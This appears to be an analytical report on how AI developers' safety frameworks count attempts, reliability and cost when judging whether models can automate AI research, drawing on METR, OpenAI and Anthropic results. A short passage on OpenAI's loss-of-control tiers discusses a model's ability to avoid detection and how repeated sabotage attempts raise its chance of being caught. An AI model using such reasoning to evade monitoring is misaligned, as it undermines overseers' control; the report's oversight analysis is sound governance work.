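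The ratios in the table describe o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models are much stronger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new METR tests of public models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier plot showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The new version adds much longer tasks and still shows exponential growth in some abilities.

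A separate METR assessment of Anthropic, summarised by The Rundown AI, found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). RE-Bench consists of such tasks, and an expert's advantage at eight hours was already narrow in 2024, so that advantage has very probably disappeared.

### Do benchmarks give AI enough labour?

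RE-Bench gave models many attempts, but most benchmarks do not. joelbkr, who works at METR, argues that many benchmark scores would be much higher if models could use "adequate" labour. By this he means letting a model use tokens until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until the tokens cost more than a person would.

In RE-Bench, the score from a single attempt usually levelled off as the attempt ran longer, even on a logarithmic time scale, while the best score from several fresh attempts kept rising. An evaluator who watched only one long run would have concluded that the model had reached its limit, even though splitting the same hours among several attempts would have produced a higher score.

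On PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one H100 chip to train an unfinished language model to do well on a given test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. joelbkr takes this as a sign that the agents could have done better on the benchmark, but the correlation could also arise because stronger agents both work longer and score higher. An evaluator could test whether more time helps by telling agents to continue, or by restarting them in the remaining time. Even the full ten hours would cost orders of magnitude less than the developers' own training of the same models, the only human work PostTrainBench offers for comparison.

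PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch. People with PhDs in the field scored about twice as high as the best agent, but their result was the best of three attempts, and they had four times as long. joelbkr thinks the difference in time was reasonable when the benchmark came out, because the best models then stopped improving after a few hours. He expects models from April 2026 to make much better use of a larger budget.

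WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator estimates that each would take a person a few hours, which amounts to hundreds of dollars of labour, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. If the person costs $300 and a run costs $3, the agent could make a hundred attempts for the same money. joelbkr thinks recent models might saturate the benchmark with comparable spending.

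The argument is strongest for tasks where the agent can tell which of its attempts is best. On WeirdML, for example, an agent could set aside some of the data it receives and use that to test each solution. Attempts to reproduce a paper are harder to judge, because the code can run without error even if the agent has misunderstood the method. More labour may also help with these tasks, but the agent has to use it to find and correct its mistakes instead of choosing among finished attempts.

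A commenter on the post objects that there are many reasons to expect logarithmic returns at best from methods like best-of-k. Such returns mean that each tenfold increase in attempts brings the same gain. If ten attempts cost $250 and improve a score by some amount, a second equal improvement takes a hundred attempts and $2,500, and a third takes a thousand attempts and $25,000. The commenter expects somewhat worse returns than this, as happens when scores are normally distributed.

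The objection is consistent with joelbkr's observation that the RE-Bench line never quite bent. A straight line against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale means that returns are logarithmic, so scores keep rising but each further gain of the same size costs more than the one before. Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on the price of an attempt and the value of the next gain. A lab might pay $25,000 to cut the cost of training its largest model by a further 2 per cent, but nobody would pay that much for a slightly better homework answer.

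Returns on a search for one rare success are also closer to linear than logarithmic while the chance of success is small, because doubling the spending nearly doubles that chance. Across many such tasks, the cost per success stays about the same until success is likely on most of the tasks the model can do at all. The commenter's reply therefore applies to gradual improvement of a score, but much less to a lab looking for a single faster kernel.

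More tokens may also hardly help on some tasks. joelbkr concedes that METR does not know the limits of using more of them. He expects large gains on big software projects that divide into parts and on experiments that reward trying many cheap options. METR's November tests included the opposite kind of task. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

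None of the designs that METR scored was useful, so the chance of a useful one could be anywhere between zero and some small percentage. Retrying would be poor value either way, because a METR researcher has to read every design. In the invented case, with a success rate of 1 per cent and a reading cost of $100 per design, the reading alone would cost about $10,000 for each useful evaluation. Better models could change this by raising the success rate, and a cheaper way to judge designs would help just as much.

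### What OpenAI's agents achieve and cost

The most detailed public figures on agents doing real research work come from OpenAI. In November 2026, the company published a second edition of *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It estimates how often coding agents complete tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without human intervention, and OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes gives these estimates:

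| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

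The rise in the success rate since March may not be entirely due to better models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they have learned which tasks agents fail at and stopped delegating them, the success rate would rise even with the same model. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which could lower the success rate.

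The formula for repeated attempts overstates what retries achieve when it is applied to an average over many tasks. The 46 per cent rate is such an average, and the formula would turn it into 95 per cent after five attempts.

The same problem affects the cost. If a lab makes one attempt at each task and gives the failures to people, it can work out the cost per success from the average success rate alone. If it retries every task until an attempt succeeds, most of the money goes on the hard tasks. For example, Codex had success rates of 90, 17 and 0.5 per cent on the three programming problems. The average of 36 per cent suggests about 2.8 attempts per success, but solving all three takes 69 attempts per problem on average.

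OpenAI's estimates also don't describe independent attempts at a fixed task. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong can step in, explain the task better or give up, and may have already tried the same request several times. For the September edition, which used an earlier method, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded and excluded uncertain cases. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Many runs that count as failures under the stricter November definition may therefore have been close to success, and a short human correction might have rescued them at lower cost than a fresh attempt.

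A scaffold must also choose among five attempts without the hindsight available to someone judging a finished session. For serving code, a lab can test the attempts and measure their speed, so retries may well raise the 25 per cent considerably. For monitoring, the agent has to raise the alarm at the right moment, and a correct warning from one of five agents is useful only if the other four do not raise so many false alarms that the warning is missed.

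OpenAI already pays for a great deal of agent work. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, up 62 per cent from September. The 90th percentile was $23,000, up 105 per cent. In mid-August the figures were just over $600 and $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that researchers burn "up to" $23,000 a day, but a tenth of them used at least that much.

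These amounts measure usage, not success. OpenAI lists several possible causes of the increase, including more activity, more expensive models and changes in how the agents work. OpenAI's own computing costs also differ from the list price and may be much lower.

Researchers seem to value the agents highly. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. In interviews, however, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

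The same figures allow a rough check on the price of an attempt. The average researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. If the top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 and the next 40 per cent at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260 per researcher. Dividing that by 5.7 gives at least $570 for eight hours of an agent's time, assuming the spending and running-time figures cover the same people and days.

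At that price, the $20 attempt in the invented case would last about 17 minutes. A two-hour attempt would cost about $143. At a 5 per cent success rate with the automatic check, each verified success would cost about $3,400, nearly three times the cost of using the human researcher. OpenAI's internal cost may be well below list price, but at such low success rates even a lab has reason to keep attempts short or stop hopeless ones early.

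## What do current safety frameworks say about attempts, reliability and cost?

None of the main safety frameworks specifies how many attempts a model gets at a research task, what share of them must succeed or who must check the results. Developers define their automation thresholds by outcomes, such as replacing a research staff or doubling the pace of progress. A model that fails most of the time can cross such a threshold if retries yield enough successes to produce that outcome. Only some definitions limit the cost of retries.

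In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its testing method once included a fixed elicitation budget of 1 per cent of compute, but the company dropped such figures in October 2024 because specific methods can become outdated.

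### Replacing Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost

Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

Anthropic's framework doesn't mention retries, but its cost clause allows them. If a researcher would do a task for $1,200, using the models can cost up to $6,000, whether that covers one long attempt or fifty failures and a success.

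The wording doesn't settle which costs count, so two careful evaluators could arrive at required success rates that differ almost sixfold. In the invented case with $20 attempts, a model must succeed at least 0.4 per cent of the time to stay within the limit if only the attempts count, 0.6 per cent if the automatic check and wrong acceptances count too, and 2.3 per cent if a person checks every result.

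Human checking also fits poorly with full replacement. Models haven't taken over the work of every researcher and engineer if an engineer still has to read fifty candidates and pick the good one, however little the models cost. On this reading, which seems the natural one, retries count towards the first case only if software or another model can judge them.

Expensive experiments allow far fewer retries. Suppose a researcher's day costs $1,200 in pay and $10,000 in chips. If both count, the limit is five times $11,200, or $56,000. If an agent has to repeat the $10,000 experiment on each attempt, that limit covers at most 5.6 attempts, so the agent must succeed about 18 per cent of the time even if its tokens are nearly free. If chips count for the agent but not for the researcher, the limit is $6,000, which doesn't cover a single attempt.

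It is also unclear whether the factor of five applies to each task or to the work as a whole. If models did half of the staff's work (measured by current cost) at a tenth of its current cost, and the other half at nine times its current cost, the total would be 4.55 times the current cost. That total is within the factor of five, but the second half of the work would exceed it if Anthropic compared tasks one by one. Comparing totals fits the wording better because the clause concerns the entire staff. Savings from cheap retries on easily checked work could then offset very expensive retries elsewhere.

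The requirement for full replacement probably excludes more models than the cost limit does. Researchers also choose what to study, and retrying helps little with that choice because models are still poor judges of research proposals. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says the model does not seem close to replacing the staff.

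### Doubling the pace of progress

The second case applies when Anthropic sees, or expects to see, capabilities advance twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

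In a footnote's example, a lab's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Each year's gain multiplies the one before, so the total gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) calculates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute still grows threefold in the year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

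Better algorithms also take more than labour, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a simple economic model called Cobb-Douglas:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up keeps growing. She tentatively puts it at about tenfold for a lab that has already been accelerating for several months.

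In the same model, doubling productivity would achieve little. Twice the labour makes algorithms improve √2, or 1.41, times as fast. In Anthropic's example, the year's total gain would be about 14-fold instead of ninefold, or about 1.2 times the normal pace of progress.

In this model, retries speed up research less than a reliable AI with the same output would, because they may use chips that experiments need. If a lab gets nine times the effective labour but its retries take up half of its experiment compute, algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast rather than three times. Getting back to three would take eighteen times the labour. A thousand parallel attempts are also more like extra staff than faster staff. The difference matters because Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that each researcher works as if ten days fitted into one, and points out that a team of ten people gets less than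 ten times as much done as one person.

Still, the doubling test handles unreliable models better than any benchmark, because nobody has to decide how many attempts to score. Retries affect the result only if they lead to better training methods and so make the models improve faster, which won't happen if they are too expensive or nobody can pick out the successes. The test also sets no cost limit, so a lab could meet it even if it spent fifty times a researcher's salary on each useful result.

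In its July revision, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress, since the trend might continue instead of accelerating. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because good ideas had become harder to find, and AI tools restored that pace. AI would then have doubled progress compared with a world without it, but the observed pace would not have changed. A lab that needed ten times as many retries each year just to keep improving at the same speed would therefore stay below the threshold.

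A doubling in the rate of progress is hard to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate that recent progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. In the footnote's example, those limits correspond to yearly gains of 17-fold and 729-fold. Anthropic can also judge this part of the threshold met based on what it expects to happen. Zinner reports that it did so on 10 November 2026, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

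Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, stronger tests of its models' aims and safeguards, and public risk reports with outside review. It also intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats from people and from AI systems, which takes more work when each result comes from fifty attempts. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in some circumstances, for example if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

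### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security.

"Impact" can include the results of retries, but it also depends on how much of the researcher's time the retries take. Suppose a good assistant would finish five tasks a week, and the model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts. With the verifier from the invented case, it needs about 111 attempts to produce five accepted successes. If the check is automatic, the attempts cost about $3,300, compared with $6,000 for an engineer's week. If the researcher has to spend 40 minutes reading each result, checking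 takes 74 hours, which is too long for the model to count as an assistant. The model is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't place it above or below High without knowing how the researchers would check its work.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research and gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is an agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If either occurs, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

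OpenAI's lagging indicator has no cost limit, so a model that relies on retries can meet it more easily than Anthropic's cost clause. A lab with enough chips can work faster by running many attempts at once and discarding most of them. A model with a low success rate could then produce a new generation of models every four weeks at twenty times the cost of human researchers. It would meet OpenAI's lagging indicator but fail Anthropic's test for replacing its staff.

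That indicator also comes very late. If "several months" means three, a lab will have gone through about three generations before meeting it, which would have taken fifteen months at 2024's pace. A lab that ran at four times the old pace for a year would never meet it. In Anthropic's example, that year would bring a gain of more than 6,500-fold, compared with 81-fold at a doubled pace. Zinner similarly argues about Anthropic that by the time benchmark trends show an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened, so a decision based on those trends can lag behind the work it should govern.

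OpenAI addresses this problem with earlier warnings. It wants to have made much of the necessary investment in safety and security by the time a model reaches High, and the leading indicator could reveal a Critical model before months of rapid progress have passed. But OpenAI gives no test for "superhuman research scientist". An agent could beat every human scientist on one attempt in fifty and produce nonsense on the rest. Its output is superhuman if a proof checker or a timer can find that one result, but the agent still depends on a scientist if only a scientist can find it. It is unclear from the definition which of these cases counts, and a company that must halt development once a model is Critical has a strong incentive to choose the narrower reading.

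At OpenAI, that choice is made inside the company. A group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic also decides for itself, but it must obtain an outside review if the risk report for a model above its threshold is heavily redacted.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules, is more explicit about the limits of testing. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds and elicitation may reveal more capability later. It also acknowledges that some tests can only rule a capability out, and that it has treated models as above a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

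This is the right way to treat a run of failures, but OpenAI doesn't state how large the safety margin should be. Before testing a model, it sets the scores that would signal that the model may have crossed a threshold, but these scores mean little unless OpenAI also fixes the number of attempts.

The same document covers self-improvement under loss of control, which has three tiers. Here OpenAI does refer to reliability. A first-tier model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of expert humans, while a second-tier model has about the impact of a human expert and can reliably avoid detection. A scaffold with a good verifier can make an unreliable model reliable at the first skill, completing complex tasks, because failed attempts do little harm.

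Avoiding detection is different because a single failure may expose the model. A model that escapes notice 90 per cent of the time has about a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so fifty times in a row. Retries make a weak researcher more productive, but they make a weak saboteur easier to catch if somebody looks into the first alarm. A single reliability requirement for both skills would therefore be too strict for research or too loose for sabotage.

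The governance framework covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The heaviest retrying may happen inside the company before release, so the framework covers only part of the activity that matters most for automated research.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds, called critical capability levels, for machine-learning research. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically.

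If every cost is included, then failed attempts, chips, checking and the repair of mistakes should all count, which settles the question Anthropic leaves open. The limit is also lower, so a model has to succeed more often to stay within it.

The word "any" makes the automation level ambiguous. If it means the model must be able to replace every such team, the level is nearly as demanding as Anthropic's full replacement, and retries would matter fairly little. If replacing one team is enough, a model could reach the level by replacing a team whose work is speeding up code. Retries would then matter a great deal, because timing the code from each attempt would identify the rare success.

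For the acceleration level, Google DeepMind requires evidence that a model has already sped up progress. Like Anthropic's doubling test, this automatically includes the effect of retries, but a forecast of faster progress is not enough to meet it. The company also uses alert thresholds, which are test results meant to give warning before a model reaches a level. These are scores on particular tasks, so they depend directly on the number of attempts. If testers give the model one attempt at each task but Google's own teams would give it fifty, the alert could come after those teams are already using the ability.

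FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027. Anthropic's determination in November is compatible with the Gemini result because Anthropic was judging the expected pace of its own research, while Google DeepMind was judging one of its models against different definitions.

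### How hard must testers try?

Before deploying a model, OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of its capabilities. Taken literally, that includes whatever a user could achieve with fifty attempts, or with five thousand. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but its current policy has no rule linking that effort to a user's budget. For one kind of biological and chemical threat, the policy describes the user as a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. An evaluator could use that description to estimate a reasonable number of attempts. For AI research, the user is Anthropic, and the factor of five is the only guide to what it might spend.

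The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring realistic retries. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can mean giving a model more computing time, better tools or extra training. This elicitation must match what realistic misusers could get out of the model and how the companies expect people to use it. Evaluators must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeated runs.

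For automated research, the expected use includes the developer's own. If its engineers would let a model try fifty times overnight and keep the fastest code, a test with one attempt doesn't match that use. However, the Code leaves the developer to decide what is enough. An evaluator could also run the test fifty times only to report a more precise average, which wouldn't show what a lab could get by timing all fifty results and keeping the fastest.

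The Frontier Model Forum's guidance ties elicitation to the resources of relevant adversaries. It would work for automated research if evaluators replaced those adversaries with the lab's own research teams, though it would still be advice that companies can ignore.

The dates in the table are those of the versions described here.

| Document | What it measures or requires | Limit on cost | Must testers match a real user's retries? |
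|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026), replacement | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | Five times the human cost | No specific rule |
| Anthropic (July 2026), doubling | Progress twice as fast, plausibly through automation | None | Retries already show up in the pace of progress |
| OpenAI (April 2025), High | Impact of a capable assistant for every researcher | None | Tests should find the full extent of ability, with no set number of attempts |
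| OpenAI (April 2025), Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | None | As for High |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Tiers of autonomy and of ability to avoid detection | None | No, but one-time results count as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025), automation | All the work of any team improving AI | Roughly the human cost, with everything included | Depends on how it sets its alert thresholds |
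| Google DeepMind (September 2025), acceleration | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | None | Retries already show up in the pace of progress |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | State-of-the-art elicitation | None, but evaluators need enough compute for repeats | Yes in principle, with no number |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Elicitation effort in proportion to the threat | What relevant adversaries could afford | Yes for adversaries, as advice |

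## How have developers' reports counted attempts, and what was disputed?

None of the main frameworks now specifies how often a model must succeed at a research task, but Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, did so for a related ability. That ability was autonomy, particularly the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that passed at least half of a set of tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours, would trigger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's next tier of safeguards. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 post about a revision of the policy, understood the rule to mean that a model passed a task if it succeeded on at least one in ten tries.

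That pass mark gave a lot of weight to occasional successes. With five tasks, for example, a model that succeeded on 10 per cent of attempts at three of them and never at the other two would meet the trigger with an average success rate of 6 per cent.

The outcome of such a rule depends on how testers apply it, because whether a model succeeds at least once in ten tries is partly luck. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10 per cent fails all ten tries at a task 35 per cent of the time. It would succeed at least once on each of the three tasks only 28 per cent of the time, so a test with ten tries per task would usually miss it. Testers would need about 39 tries at each task to catch it 95 per cent of the time.

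### Was the 2023 trigger binding?

In May 2024, Anthropic reported its tests of Claude 3 Opus, including five autonomy tasks. The company's evaluators did not believe the model had crossed any "yellow line", Anthropic's term for the score above which it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic calls the capability itself the "red line".

According to the October post, the 2023 policy defined an ASL-3 model as one that scored 50 per cent, so Anthropic had turned a binding limit into a mere warning without amending its policy. Claude 3 had not reached that score, so the complaint was about what the company would do when a later model did. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the two sides differed only in wording, because crossing the yellow line should trigger the next tier of safeguards.

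Another commenter checked the original text and found that the 50 per cent applied to a whole class of tasks with certain properties. The five tasks were a sample from that class, so Anthropic could use them as a warning test without changing its policy. The critic accepted this, apologised and corrected the accusation everywhere else they had made it.

The commenter still thought the warning was poor. A warning should come before the red line, but a result on five tasks is a noisy estimate. A model that could pass 60 per cent of the whole class would pass two or fewer of five randomly chosen tasks 32 per cent of the time. In those cases it would cross the red line without triggering the warning. The commenter guessed that Anthropic might have meant the one-in-ten rule to provide a safety margin, but that works only if the red line requires more reliable success on each task than the warning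 does.

### The retries that early tests left out

Anthropic's October 2024 revision replaced the trigger with a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or by causing two years' worth of progress in one year, which Anthropic put at roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective training compute. The revision kept the two-to-eight-hour tasks as an earlier checkpoint. It did not specify how often a model had to succeed to reach either one.

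Besides dropping its fixed elicitation budget, Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

Anthropic also admitted that some earlier tests had neglected retries. It wrote that they "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as best-of-n and chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in writing before it answers). The Claude 3 report had already stated, "We expect we have substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". The post's author therefore didn't believe Anthropic's new assurance that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

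The Anthropic employee conceded that the testing had significantly under-elicited Claude 3, but argued that the model had been so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have made it reach them. The critic had already agreed on that point, so the remaining dispute was about how Anthropic had described its testing.

If a model is far below a threshold, there is good reason not to worry about imperfect elicitation, but testing with single attempts can exaggerate the gap. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts seems far below a 50 per cent threshold, yet in fifty attempts it will probably succeed at least once, which may be enough for a lab with a good verifier. An evaluator who hasn't tried best-of-n therefore can't be sure how far the model is from the threshold.

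### A larger token budget for o3

In April 2025, METR published tests of OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini on HCAST, its set of software tasks. A reader noticed that these models could use up to 16 million tokens on a task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been limited to 2 million. The reader asked whether the higher limit explained some of the improvement, but acknowledged that Claude usually submitted its answer well before reaching its limit.

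METR's staff answered that they had chosen 2 million tokens as a limit high enough not to hold a model back. They mostly did not expect a larger budget to help, because agents' performance seemed to level off quite early. They added that the choice might be out of date and that a colleague was reconsidering it.

If a model stops long before its token limit, raising the limit probably won't improve that run. But 16 million tokens would also be enough for eight separate runs of 2 million each, and on RE-Bench the best of several fresh runs kept improving after a single run had levelled off. METR's answer therefore applies to longer runs, but not to a larger number of runs. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its budget, an evaluator would have to give each model the same total number of tokens and let it divide them among attempts, with some way of choosing the best result.

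### What the best score shows

In April 2026, Anthropic published scores for three successive Claude models on its automated research tasks, alongside the time that a person would need to reach a given score:

| Task | Statistic | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | Best speed-up | 252× | 190× (427× with an experimental scaffold) | 399× | 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
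| Forecasting a time series | Error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | Average speed-up | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | Above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | Highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a new compiler | Share of complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

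In its table, Anthropic reports the best result for the kernel and robot tasks but the average for language-model training. It doesn't give the number of attempts alongside the scores, so a reader can't tell whether the best kernel came from five runs or five hundred.

On the kernel task, the scaffold mattered more than the choice of model. Opus 4.6 scored just below the eight-hour mark with the standard scaffold, worse than its predecessor, but far above the 40-hour mark with the experimental one. That higher score also beat the one Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, got with the standard scaffold. A scaffold can raise a score by making more attempts or by helping the model use each attempt better, and Opus 4.6's two scores alone don't show which happened here.

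Making more attempts can push a best score past a mark even when the model and scaffold stay the same. Suppose the speedups from a model's kernels were normally distributed, with a mean of 150 times and a standard deviation of 40. The best of ten attempts would average about 212 times, and the best of a hundred about 250. The best of ten would typically pass the eight-hour mark, which a single attempt would typically miss.

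A maximum shows that a model has produced a result at least once, as long as the measurement is sound. Anthropic's staff checked every top-scoring run, which makes the figures in the table more trustworthy than raw maxima. But a maximum doesn't show how many attempts failed before the success or how likely the model is to repeat it. The maximum is the cautious choice for a rule-out evaluation, because if the best of many attempts falls short, the typical attempt does too. If the maximum exceeds the threshold, the model may be able to do such work routinely or only occasionally.

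Mythos Preview passed every four-hour and eight-hour mark, and two of the three 40-hour marks. It missed the one for the compiler.

Anthropic counted attempts much more clearly in other parts of the same document. In a biology test, each model made eight attempts at designing RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared the mean with the scores of 57 human participants. Mythos Preview's mean placed it in the top quarter but below the best person. Some single runs came much closer to that person's score on the prediction half of the task, so the model would have looked stronger if Anthropic had used the best of eight.

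The company's hacking tests also show how quickly a rare success can become routine. Anthropic initially found that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. It then built a formal test with 250 trials, five for each of 50 kinds of crash. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, and in September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of the 250 trials. The formal test left out some of the browser's defences, so its results may not be directly comparable with the earlier figure. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes also relied on the same two bugs, so the 250 trials provided less varied evidence than their number suggests. Anthropic therefore ran a second version without crashes from those bugs.

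### From test scores to staff opinions

Anthropic did not use the research scores to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the automation threshold. It had used the tasks to rule out that a model had crossed it, but recent models no longer failed them. Anthropic had already turned to its employees to judge Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low and described Opus 4.6 as far from able to automate all the work involved. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent. Anthropic followed up with the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had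 become more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffold. Anthropic didn't ask people to clarify their answers, but suspected that these numbers would fall if it did, as they had for Opus 4.6.

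The surveys in effect count attempts differently from the kernel test. One excellent run is enough to set the kernel test's best score, but an employee judging whether a model could replace someone will probably think of its usual performance, because a colleague who did excellent work once in fifty tries would be a poor replacement. The question about scaffolds could in principle cover a system that retries each task and keeps the best result, but respondents would have to imagine how well it would work.

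Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because of its own experience using the model. The company had tried to automate its daily work with the model, which did not seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The official responsible for the scaling policy made that judgement by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for the judgement is hard to explain to outsiders, because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

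Anthropic also considered whether a model could greatly speed up research through a few narrow abilities without replacing most of the staff. This possibility matters most for cheap resampling, since a lab could search for rare successes in the few kinds of work it can check automatically. Anthropic judged it unlikely by default, because so much talent and compute already goes into improving models that narrow help would have to be extreme and consistent to make a dramatic difference. It expected its staff to easily notice help on that scale. This argument is reasonable for a large effect, but it provides no way to measure a smaller one that is growing.

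Anthropic did measure faster progress. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into an index of ability, fitted one straight line to earlier models and another to later ones, and compared the slopes. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the first line ended and the second began. Anthropic nevertheless attributed the change to human research. The people behind the main advances reported that AI models had given them no significant help. Any AI help would have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview did not exist when they made those advances.

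Several employees had claimed that Mythos Preview made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it looked mainly at positive claims, which probably explains some of the difference. The most impressive of many claims will tend to look weaker when checked, just as the fastest of fifty timings will tend to be slower when repeated.

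Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Cotra's square-root model gives a factor of about 1.5 in the example from Anthropic's policy. Both estimates are below the threshold, but they differ a lot in how much more productivity it would take to reach it.

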